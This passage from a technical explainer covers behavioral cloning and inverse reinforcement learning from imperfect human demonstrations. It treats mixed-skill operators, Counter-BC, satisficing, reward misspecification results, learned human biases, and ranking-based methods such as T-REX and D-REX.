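A clone can still do better than a misinformed majority if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 50%. If both write equally often about both subjects, a clone that copies them exactly also scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the clone scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, without any change of temperature. But non-experts may write most of the text on a popular subject like law. If the lawyer writes only 10% of the legal text, the clone's score on legal questions falls to 18%.

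Abreu and colleagues prove that a clone of two experts can outperform both only if an expert's share of the text about a question tends to be larger where their answers are better. In their simulations, a model could reach high accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

Robot demonstrations usually aren't sorted this way, because every operator does the same task. A standard dataset for this problem, which Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues described in 2021, contains 300 recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and drop it in the right bin. Of the six operators, two were better, two were okay and two were worse.

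Pooling recordings from operators of different skill gives the slower ones more influence, because behavioral cloning gives each situation–action pair equal weight and slow demonstrations contain more pairs. If a skilled operator needs 150 steps and a clumsy one needs 300, the clumsy one supplies two-thirds of the training data from the same number of attempts. The clumsy recordings also contain many situations that a skilled operator never gets into, and in those the policy has only the clumsy operator to copy.

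In chess, a designer can use ratings to choose which players to copy. Badanin trained a model on about a billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. Playing its most probable moves against a weakened Stockfish, the model earned a rating of 1837 on the engine's own scale, which isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised that to 1890. Ratings are based on who won, so they add evidence about success that the moves alone don't contain. A log of people picking up cans has similar evidence if someone records which attempts worked, but a log of people giving advice may have no comparable record of success.

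### Left or right around the obstacle

Demonstrations from two skilled people can also be hard to combine, because the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If one driver steers 10 degrees left around a pothole and another steers 10 degrees right, the average is to drive straight into it.

A policy that predicts probabilities can still have this problem if it can represent only one bell curve, as is true of many policies for continuous actions. The best-fitting curve for these drivers is centered on 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 10. Sampling from it gives an angle within 5 degrees of straight ahead about 38% of the time. Taking the most probable action removed the random slips earlier, but here it gives exactly 0 degrees.

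A policy that can represent two separate peaks can choose a side, but it also has to keep to that side. If it samples a new angle several times a second, it may go left, then right, and end up in the hole. Committing to a short sequence of actions, as in action chunking, makes this less likely.

A label that identifies the strategy solves the problem more directly, because the policy can then learn each strategy separately. Badanin did this for chess styles. A language model described how each side had played, based on measured features of the game, and the chess model learned to choose moves that fit a description. When prompted to castle queenside, it did so in 94% of games against Stockfish, up from 13%. The descriptions are guesses based on the moves, though, so a player who pushed pawns by accident gets the same label as one who pushed them as part of a plan.

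### Guessing what the person meant

Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, wrote several repairs for imperfect demonstrations as versions of one loss:

L(π) = −Σ Σ w(s, a′) log π(a′ | s)

The first sum runs over the recorded situation–action pairs. The second runs over the actions a′ that the person might have intended in that situation, and the weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the learner trusts each one. Plain cloning uses only the recorded action and gives it a weight of 1, which assumes that the person meant everything they did.

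One repair, ILEED, sets the weight to the demonstrator's estimated skill in that situation, so nobody has to supply a score. According to Sagheb and Losey, the method treats consistent behavior as a sign of skill and variable behavior as a sign of low skill. This brings back the assumption that good performers are consistent. The commuter, who makes the same mistake on 48 evenings out of 50, would look like an expert, while someone who alternates between two good routes would look like a novice.

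Another repair, BCND, trains in rounds and weights each recorded action by the probability that the previous round's policy gave it. Suppose people turn left 60% of the time and right 40%. The first policy learns that 60/40 split. The second round weights the left turns by 0.6 and the right turns by 0.4, so the ratio becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69/31. The third round gives about 77/23. The policy gradually settles on the most common action, much as it would at a low temperature. The method assumes that what people usually do is what they intend, and it fails when most of the demonstrations are bad.

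Sagheb and Losey's own method, Counter-BC, also considers actions that nobody took. The learner may treat any action within a distance Δ (delta) of the recorded one as what the person meant. It weights these actions by the policy's current probabilities for them, rescaled to add up to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks any one action within that distance. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs in similar situations, so training with this freedom moves the policy toward a simple, smooth rule that stays close to all the recorded actions.

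To test Counter-BC, researchers had 20 people each steer a robot arm with a joystick for two minutes, trying to hit an air hockey puck, which they sometimes missed or struck off-center. The researchers pooled this data and trained policies on random samples of it, ranging from 10 to 160 seconds. Over 50 training runs per method, robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often on average than those trained with plain cloning, BCND or a simplified form of skill weighting.

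On the can task with six operators, Counter-BC's success rate was 21% higher than plain cloning's in relative terms, and 13% higher than the skill weighting's. The skill weighting was a simplified version of ILEED that, unlike the original, didn't use labels for who made each recording, so this is not a full test of ILEED. When simulated people acted perfectly except for occasional random actions, BCND sometimes did better than Counter-BC, because BCND's assumption about the most common action was exactly right.

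The designer has to choose Δ, and Sagheb and Losey recommend larger values for novices and smaller ones for experts. Like β in a Boltzmann planner, Δ is an assumption made in advance about how unreliable the person is. If Δ is too large, the policy oversimplifies and can do worse than plain cloning. The method also assumes that everyone has the same goal and that the intended behavior is simple. If all 20 players had swung a little late, their recordings would have agreed, and the loss would not have favored better timing.

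When the demonstrations show two good strategies, Sagheb and Losey expect the policy to collapse onto one, such as always passing an obstacle on the right. That would be fine for the pothole. But if Δ were more than 10 degrees, going straight ahead would be within the allowed distance of both kinds of recording, and the loss would favor it.

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) base *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* on Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing hard decisions look for an option that is good enough and don't keep searching for the best one. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content not to have crashed. Shah and colleagues therefore train a policy whose results the demonstrator would accept, without trying to work out the demonstrator's minimum standard.

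The designer first lists cost features, quantities of which less is better, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. For each feature, training compares an attempt by the policy with a demonstration:

shortfall = max(0, α × (policy's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

The number α sets the required margin and is unrelated to the entropy weight in IRL. If α = 1 and a demonstration has a rotation cost of 5, a policy with a cost of 7 has a shortfall of 3, and one with a cost of 4.5 has a shortfall of 0.5. At a cost of 4 or less, the shortfall is zero and the demonstration stops influencing training on that feature. As the policy improves, the clumsy demonstrations stop influencing training first and the best ones continue to, so nobody has to estimate how skilled each demonstrator was.

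If the policy does at least as well as the demonstrator on every feature, a demonstrator who judges by a weighted sum of those features, with no negative weights, will accept it wherever they accepted their own attempt. The method's model of the human is contained in its list of features. A pilot may rotate the craft to get a better view of the ground, but that reason isn't on the list, so the method treats the rotation as something to reduce.

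In the main version of the method, the policy practices in the environment, so it isn't cloning. A second version uses only the recordings, starting from a cloned policy and reweighting the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues tested both on demonstrations from a partly trained program. In a pole-balancing game, the demonstrations scored 116 on average, plain cloning 70 and the recordings-only version 200. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, plain cloning scored 671, the recordings-only version 570 and the version with practice 1,470. The version with practice also clearly beat cloning when the demonstrations were lunar landings by human players.

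Shah and colleagues expect such gains in score only when the cost features come close to describing the true reward. They also tried learning the features from judgments about which demonstrations were acceptable. The resulting policy was the best on a simulated walking robot. But on the lunar lander with demonstrations generated by a program, it scored −269, while the version with hand-chosen features scored 268.

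## What inverse reinforcement learning does when its model of the demonstrator is wrong

Suppose someone watches another episode instead of going to bed on 80% of nights. A designer applies IRL to a log of those nights, using a Boltzmann planner with β = 1. Under this planner, the odds of watching are exp(d) to 1, where d is the reward for watching minus the reward for going to bed. The observed odds are 4 to 1, so d = ln 4, or about 1.39. The inferred reward is therefore higher for watching, and a system that maximizes it starts the next episode every night.

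If watching is worth 1 and going to bed is worth 0, the IRL system earns 1.0 per night, while a cloned policy that copies the 80/20 split earns 0.8. If the episode is only tempting, and sleep is worth 1 and watching 0, the IRL system earns 0 and the clone earns 0.2, because it copies a good decision one night in five.

A planner can allow for temptation by including a pull t toward the screen, which affects what the person does without making the episode any better for them:

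P(watch) / P(bed) = exp(d + t)

With t = 2.39, the same log gives d = −1, so the system infers that sleep is better by 1 and turns off the television.

The log therefore fits at least three descriptions of this person. Watching may be better by 1.39, with β = 1. It may be better by 1, with a slightly more reliable person (β = 1.39). Or sleep may be better by 1, with a pull of 2.39 toward watching. All three predict the same 80%, so a longer log wouldn't distinguish them. Confusing the first two doesn't change the designer's decision, but overlooking the pull makes it wrong every night.

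### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the planner are harmless for each of the three standard planners. They write f for the planner that the designer assumes and g for the one the person really uses. If the person's true reward is R, the recordings show the policy g(R). With unlimited recordings, IRL finds a reward R′ that would produce the same policy under the assumed planner:

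f(R′) = g(R)

The planner is misspecified if f and g differ. The error is harmless if R′ and R are equivalent whenever this equation holds. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, R′ and R have the same optimal policies, so a system that fully optimizes R′ does as well as one that fully optimizes R. Under the stricter one, R′ and R rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also assume that the person never does anything that f rules out, because if the person did, no reward would fit and the outcome would depend on the details of the algorithm.

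An IRL system that models the demonstrator as perfectly optimal infers a reward under which everything the person does is optimal, including any mistakes.

**Boltzmann rationality** is much more forgiving under the weaker standard. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies if and only if the person gives every action some probability and, in every situation, the best action is also the most likely one:

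argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q\*(s, a)

Here argmax is the action with the highest value, or several actions if they tie. The condition arises because a Boltzmann planner makes the best action the most common, so IRL, which inverts the planner, takes the most common action to be the best. As long as the best action is the most common, the mistakes can follow any pattern. The person who watches on 80% of nights satisfies the condition if watching is better for them and violates it if sleeping is better.

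IRL can infer the wrong reward even when the demonstrator uses a standard planner, if it isn't the one IRL assumes. The maximum causal entropy walker described earlier chose between a single path with a reward of −5 on the left and a fork with two paths of −5.5 each on the right, and went right 55% of the time. From this, Boltzmann IRL with β = 1 would infer that the right-hand paths are better by about 0.2, although they are worse by 0.5.

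Under the stricter standard, Boltzmann IRL is robust only to a wrong β. Suppose a person values sleep at 2, reading at 1 and television at 0, but sleeps on 50% of nights, reads on 20% and watches television on 30%. The inferred reward has the right optimal policy, because the person chooses sleep most often. But it ranks television above reading, because the person watches more often than they read. If a noisy neighbor makes sleep impossible one night, a system that follows this ranking turns on the television, even though the person values reading more.

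β can depend on the person's reward function as a whole, so someone who takes more care when more is at stake causes no trouble. But it has to be the same in every situation. A person who is careful at work and careless at home is not Boltzmann-rational with a single β, and the inferred ranking of their policies can be wrong.

**Maximum causal entropy** tolerates a wrong entropy weight α under the stricter standard, and again nothing else. Under the weaker standard it tolerates more, but Skalse and Abate could not find a simple description of which demonstrators it covers. They place its robustness between that of the other two.

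These results favor Boltzmann rationality, but the condition on the most common action is hard for real people to meet. It fails whenever a habit, temptation or false belief makes the wrong action the most common one.

### Wrong discounts and wrong dynamics

None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong environment dynamics, even under the weaker standard. The discount result surprised Skalse and Abate because designers choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and it's hard to work out afterwards which γ a person used.

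Suppose, for example, that visiting a shop works like a loan, giving someone a reward of 95 now and a penalty of 100 one step later. At γ = 0.95, the loan is worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0, so a person with this discount behaves the same whether or not their reward function includes the loan. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 95 − 99 = −4. Lending 95 and getting back 100 one step later is also worth 0 at γ = 0.95, but it is worth 4 at γ = 0.99.

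If a designer wrongly assumes γ = 0.99, IRL infers the same reward in all these cases, because the person acts the same way in each. But if the visit itself is worth 1, then at γ = 0.99 it is worth −3 with the loan and 5 with the reverse loan, so the inferred reward must be wrong in at least one case. The loan is an example of potential shaping, with a potential of 100 at the shop. Skalse and Abate's proof covers any planner whose behavior doesn't change under potential shaping, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next.

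The argument for the dynamics is similar, except that reward moves between the chance outcomes of an action. In an example from a later paper by Skalse and Abate, an agent moves on a grid. On slippery ground, an attempt to move right takes the agent right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one-third, and the other directions slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any movement with a rightward part and −1 for any with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Under the second function, an attempt to go right on slippery ground is worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, the same as under the first, and every other action also has the same value under both. On dry ground, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

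Someone who believes the ground is slippery would therefore act the same under either reward function. If the designer assumes they know it is dry, IRL can't tell whether they want to go right or left.

An IRL model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this error and found that its results can be catastrophic.

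### Why a wrong β changed the muddy walk

A wrong β can change the route the system takes. In the muddy-path example, β = 1 gave a mud penalty of 4.2 and β = 0.5 gave 6.4, and only the lower penalty sent the system through the mud after the fence went up.

The theorem holds before the fence is added. Both penalties make the dry path better, so they rank the walker's policies in the same order. But the fence changes the dynamics, and the guarantee for β applies only to the environment in which the walker was recorded.

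Fixing the step cost at 1 also means that an error in β changes how much distance the system will accept to avoid mud. Suppose the walker's true β is 0.5, the true penalty is 6.4, and the designer assumes β = 1. If the step cost could vary, the designer could infer a reward half the size of the true one, which would lead to the same route. With the step cost fixed, only the mud penalty can adjust to make up for the error.

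One advantage of a fixed cost is that it can expose the wrong β. Suppose the recordings had also included a second bus stop with the eight-step dry path. At β = 1, the walks from the first stop would require a penalty of 4.2 and those from the second 5.7. No single penalty fits both, so the designer would know that something in the model was wrong. The theorem assumes that this kind of conflict doesn't occur. Skalse and Abate show that, otherwise, restricting the reward functions leaves their positive results largely unchanged.

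### How far off the inferred reward can be

In their first results, Skalse and Abate counted any difference in the optimal policies, however small, as a failure. They assumed that a nearly correct discount would give a nearly correct ranking of policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they tested this by measuring the distance between the inferred reward and the true one.

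To compute the distance, they remove from each reward function whatever doesn't affect its ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. They scale what remains to a length of 1 and take half the distance between the two results. Two rewards that rank policies identically are at distance 0, two that rank them in opposite order are at distance 1, and unrelated rewards are at about 0.5. In the opening example, if the person is only tempted, the inferred reward is at distance 1 from the true one. The distance also limits what a system can lose by optimizing the wrong reward:

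loss ≤ constant × distance × (best possible total − worst possible total)

Inverse reinforcement learning that models the person as a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy planner infers a reward within a chosen distance ε of the person's own reward exactly when the person acts as that planner would with some reward within ε of their own. A designer can rarely check whether this condition holds.

Errors in the discount factor γ or the dynamics turned out to be worse than presumed. However small the error in either, no limit below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards holds for every reward function, so the inferred reward can be as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be.

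The loan example shows how this can be true but matter less than it seems. If the person's γ is 0.95 and the designer assumes 0.9501, a loan of 95 changes the value of visiting the shop by only 0.01. To change it by 4, the person would have to receive 38,000 and repay 40,000 a step later. The smaller the error in γ, the more extreme the rewards must be to cause these failures, and a designer who knows that no such loans exist can exclude those rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of these failures, but they add that this isn't straightforward because the true reward has to remain among the candidates.

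They also considered a person whose behavior differs only slightly from the assumed planner's. If the assumed planner's policies change smoothly with the reward, as those of the two noisy planners do, the inferred reward can be close to the opposite of the true one. For example, someone who watches on 50.1% of nights seems to prefer watching by 0.004, while someone who watches on 49.9% seems to prefer sleep by the same amount.

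In this case the loss from the mistake is only 0.004 a night. The mistake would be serious if a person chose almost at random between things that mattered a great deal to them. Ignoring very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of loans that don't affect behavior, plus a weak preference.

Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult. They recommend that designers examine inferred rewards carefully, combine demonstrations with other data, and use methods that allow for the reward being partly wrong.

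### When a better planner gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, although it also began with a bad case. In a simplified version, a person sets a slider between 0 and 1, and a number θ (theta) describes which end they prefer. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is close to 0 they greatly overestimate the value of a tiny stretch around 1. The stretch can be so narrow that they almost never land in it, so a Boltzmann planner describes them almost perfectly. But if the only demonstration shows the slider at 1, IRL infers that θ is about 1 when it is about 0.

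They prove that such a person exists for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed planner and any set of recordings. The person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the planner's in every situation and for every reward, and the recorded actions are the ones the person is most likely to take. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible.

This person is very contrived, because the quirks have to sit exactly on the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice. Their main result rules it out by assuming that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward's parameters, is curved everywhere like a hill with a single peak. The assumption applies to the person's real planner and the assumed one, and a number c > 0 measures the least curvature. Then

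average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here compares the action probabilities of the real and assumed planners, under the true reward and in the situations the person visits. As the assumed planner gets closer to the real one by this measure, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion.

The opening example is a simple case of this relationship, because the inferred value of d is off by exactly t, the pull that the designer left out. A pull of 0.1 would reverse the decision only if the person's real preference for sleep were weaker than 0.1. The tempted viewer's pull was 2.39, so the Boltzmann planner described this person poorly, and the system made the wrong choice every night.

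The curve isn't always hill-shaped. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. A recording of a single step up would then fit both ranges.

The same assumption explains why this result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount, so under their assumptions a small error in γ has a limited effect. But if the reward function may include loans of any size, changing the size has no effect on behavior. The log-probability is then flat in that direction, so c is 0 and the bound no longer applies. Skalse and Abate also criticize measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling a reward moves its parameters but changes no decision, while two tiny rewards with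 opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

The bound for the discount is also loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discounts of 0.9 and 0.95, it allows a KL divergence of up to 80, but the divergence in the opening example is about 0.6. The bound shows that better planners eventually help, but it is too loose to show that any particular planner is good enough.

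Hong and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, starting with three small grids. The demonstrator could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal whose value the learner had to infer, and moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves went wrong, and others cared too little about later rewards. The learner assumed neither bias. With both biases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

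The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the unknown reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the thrust of their engines, and others hadn't finished learning to fly.

For a test with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They cloned a policy from the pooled recordings and used it as the true model of human behavior. The learner's planner began as a near-optimal pilot. As they mixed in more of the cloned policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small error in the planner caused a large error in the reward.

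This is encouraging, but the improvement in the planner came from behavioral cloning. The researchers could mix in a model that imitated people's crashes, so they didn't have to find out why people crash. They also knew where the pad was and had only one number to infer. A designer who wants to learn what someone values usually has neither advantage.

### Mistakes that reveal more than perfect choices

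IRL gets the tempted viewer's preferences wrong only because the designer doesn't know about the temptation. If the model includes the temptation, with its pull set to 2.39, IRL recovers the preference for sleep exactly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what a learner can infer when it knows the person's bias, and what happens when it wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality.

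The experimenters used simulated people because they could not choose a real person's biases or check an inferred reward against that person's true one. Asking people for their preferences would still require an assumption about how people report them. The experimenters simulated each bias by changing one part of the calculation a perfect planner uses to value each action. Some demonstrators overestimated their control over chance events, some were optimistic, some cared too little about the future, and some judged a whole experience by its best moment.

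The first experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behavior and updated its beliefs about 64 possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. For every bias they simulated except loss aversion, seven of the eight, a learner that knew about the bias did better than a learner watching a perfect planner for at least one strength of the bias. The learner did best with a demonstrator who had a fairly strong optimism bias, followed by one who underestimated their control over events and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 10.

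These comparisons use the most favorable strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the comparisons show that a bias can help a learner who knows about it, but not that it usually does.

A person who sometimes errs can reveal more about their reward than one who acts perfectly, because how often they err depends on how much is at stake. Someone who always takes the better of two options acts the same whether the difference in reward is 0.1 or 10. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the better option about 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and almost always when it is 10. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with only two actions, the reward can be identified completely from Boltzmann-rational behavior but not at all from perfect behavior.

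Short-sightedness can help for a different reason, as a simulated driving task showed. The driver had to merge into another lane, and the learner had to infer which of four rewards the driver had, which differed in how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two other cars whatever their reward. Those who planned three or five steps ahead did the same unless they valued speed highly, in which case they left the road to overtake, so the learner could tell that they valued speed highly.

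| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Reward earned, relative to the true reward's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The log loss comes from a learner that keeps a probability for each reward. Guessing uniformly among the four rewards gives a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386, so the most far-sighted driver taught this learner almost nothing. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to giving the true reward a probability of about 50%. The last two columns come from a second method, which infers a single reward. Its similarity score is at most 1. The car earned less with the poorly inferred reward, but its earnings fell much less than the similarity score did, perhaps because merging is reasonable under most of the rewards.

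Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, regardless of the person's actual bias. In both the random environments and the driving task, this harmed learning much more than the biases did when the learner knew about them. Some results were worse than if the learner had ignored the behavior and kept its initial beliefs. For a learner that initially considers all 64 rewards equally likely, this means a log loss above ln 64, or about 4.2.

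In one example, there is a small reward nearby and a large one farther away. A person who doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider the large reward goes for the small one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality takes this as evidence that the near reward is almost as good as the far one. But the person's choice is no evidence about the far reward, because they never considered it.

When the learner knew the kind of bias but was wrong about its strength, in many cases it still did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed planning horizon. An approximate model is also enough in the tempted viewer's case. A designer who sets the pull at 2 instead of 2.39 infers that sleep is better by 0.61, which is the wrong amount but leads to the right decision, as would any pull above 1.39.

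Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot. That might be practical for driving, but it wouldn't help with old recordings, because the demonstrators' biases can't be changed afterward.

### Learning the planner from data

Because knowing the bias helps so much, researchers have tried to build it into the planner. Skalse and Abate cite work by Evans and colleagues on IRL for people who discount hyperbolically, and by Singh and colleagues on IRL for people who are sensitive to risk. Both approaches require someone to choose the bias beforehand, so neither would include the viewer's temptation.

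Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's bias from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to plan the way a simulated, biased demonstrator did, and used it to infer rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behavior alone can't separate a planner from a reward, so Shah and colleagues needed further assumptions. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in many similar tasks, and they tried two ways of learning the planner. One used some tasks with known rewards. The other assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal and started the network from an optimal planner.

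Known rewards help because they let us infer the planner from the person's behavior. Suppose we know that sleep is better by 1 on weeknights, and the person still watches on 80% of them. The log odds of watching are ln 4, or 1.39, so the pull of the screen must be 2.39. If the same person watches on 95% of weekend nights, the log odds are ln 19, or 2.94, and subtracting the pull leaves a preference for watching of 0.55. A designer who ignored the pull would have estimated that preference at 2.94. The calculation assumes that the planner is the same across tasks, so it is wrong if the screen is more tempting at weekends.

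The other approach, starting from near-optimal behavior, works only if the bias is mild. If the demonstrator usually does the wrong thing, a network that starts from an optimal planner will probably fit a wrong reward to the behavior before it learns the bias.

In Shah and colleagues' 2019 study, inferring rewards with a learned planner could work better than assuming the wrong planner, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning program with a neural network. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit as very limited and note that Shah's team attributed this to the network's brittleness.

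The network's own errors distort the inferred reward because IRL attributes them to the person. If the network underestimates the log odds of an action by 0.5, the inferred reward for that action has to rise by 0.5 to compensate. The network can therefore capture the person's bias and still introduce errors as large as those it removes. An exact planner has no such errors, so it can do better even with a mistaken model of the person. Better networks might change this result, but they would still require known rewards or an assumption that the person is near-optimal.

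### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

A smaller fix keeps the Boltzmann planner but fits it to each person separately. Suppose three people repeatedly choose between the same two options and pick A 60%, 73% and 95% of the time. If they share a reward that is higher by 1 for A, their β values are about 0.4, 1 and 2.9. Pooling their choices would treat them as one moderately reliable person, while fitting them separately gives the most reliable person more influence.

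*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) introduces IRLEED, which estimates how variable each demonstrator's actions are and how far the reward each one seems to pursue deviates from a shared reward. The method requires no prior information about which demonstrators are experts.

The second estimate can correct some systematic errors. Suppose A is really better by 1, and three equally reliable people have pulls of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 toward it. They seem to prefer A by 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which average to the correct value. But if all three are tempted by the same amount, the method counts the temptation as part of the shared reward. It would then infer that most viewers want to stay up, and rate those who do so most consistently as the most skilled. More demonstrators help only to the extent that their errors differ. Otherwise the designer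 needs evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as known rewards or a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best.

### Keeping every reward that fits

IRL can also return the set of all rewards compatible with the behavior, called the feasible set. If the demonstrator plans perfectly, this set contains every reward that makes the behavior optimal. For an imperfect demonstrator, the designer can widen the set to include every reward under which the behavior is good enough.

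Suppose a designer believes that the viewer loses at most 0.3 per night, on average, through bad decisions. If watching is better by d, the viewer loses d on the 20% of nights when they go to bed, so d can be at most 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If sleep is better by d, they lose d on the other 80%, so d can be at most 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The feasible set contains every preference between these two limits. IRL with a Boltzmann planner would have returned only one of them, watching being better by 1.39, with no indication that sleep might be better.

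A cautious system could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over this set. Always starting the next episode could lose 0.375 a night, and never starting it could lose 1.5. If the system starts it with probability p, the worst-case loss is the larger of 0.375p and 1.5(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.8, where both equal 0.3.

So the cautious system watches on 80% of nights, as the person did. The two would match with other numbers too, because the designer assumed only a limit on how much the person's own policy loses. Copying that policy guarantees a loss within the limit, and when there are only two options, no other policy has as good a guarantee.

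To do better than the person, the designer has to assume more, for example that the person loses, on average, less than 80% of what is at stake each night. If sleep were better, someone who watches on 80% of nights would lose exactly 80%. So the assumption rules out sleep being better, and the system can start the next episode every time. But the assumption is false for the tempted viewer.

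## The two methods compared on the same demonstrations

In experiments that train both methods on the same demonstrations, behavioral cloning learns from the demonstrations alone, while inverse reinforcement learning usually also practices in the environment and is sometimes told which demonstrations are better. When inverse reinforcement learning scores higher, the cause may be the inferred reward, the practice, or the added information.

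### Ranked attempts

The tempted viewer's log was consistent with opposite preferences because it recorded only what the viewer did. If the viewer looked back and rated the nights of sleep above the nights of television, a system could work out that sleep was better, even though the viewer rarely chose it. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) uses this kind of evidence. Brown, Goo and colleagues designed it for people who perform a task badly but can tell a better attempt from a worse one (*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, 2019).

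T-REX starts from recordings ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give each situation a reward, so that the better of any two recordings gets the higher total. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals of two recordings, the network's probability that the second is better is

P(second is better) = exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For each pair of recordings, training raises the predicted probability that the higher-ranked one is better. An all-zero reward, which fits any unranked behavior, gives 50% for every pair, so a ranking rules it out. A program then practices the task by reinforcement learning with the learned reward.

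The formula is a Boltzmann planner with β = 1, applied to a choice between two recordings. T-REX therefore still assumes a model of a person, but of the judge rather than the demonstrator. This helps when someone judges better than they act, as the tempted viewer might the next morning.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. The demonstrations for each game were 12 full playthroughs by a program at successive stages of its training, ranked by true score. The table shows some of the results.

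| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning from observation | Adversarial imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 0.28 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 0.28 | 587 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 370 | 1,033 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and both competing methods in seven. The cloning method was at a disadvantage because it saw only the screen and had to infer the demonstrator's actions. On Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the reward T-REX learned was useless and cloning did better. In three simulated robot tasks, robots trained with T-REX usually traveled farther than those trained by cloning. In one exception, a four-legged robot called Ant traveled 54.6 units in its best demonstration, 26.6 after cloning and 7.3 after T-REX.

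The ranking in these tests came from the game's score, which a designer with no reward function wouldn't have. So Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to watch pairs of games and pick the better one. Ranking 12 recordings takes only 66 comparisons, and six workers judged each pair. The majority choice matched the true order 88% of the time for Breakout but only 59% for Enduro. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games, but its Enduro score fell from 587 to 0.03. In the simulated robot tasks, it also worked when attempts were ranked by the order in which the learning program produced them, on the assumption that later ones were better.

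Only one test used demonstrations by people. Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings by novices in each of five games and ranked them by score. T-REX scored 6,869 on Q\*bert, compared with 875 for the best novice, and it also beat the best novice on Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It did worse than the best novice on Ms. Pac-Man and on Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 and the best novice scored 2,600. There is no cloning score for these five games, so the results don't show whether T-REX beats behavioral cloning on the same recordings.

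### A ranking made by adding noise

D-REX, or Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, does without a judge. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, build the ranking from a cloned policy:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the cloned policy with different amounts of noise. At a noise level of 0.5, for example, half of its actions are random.
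3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and practice with that reward.

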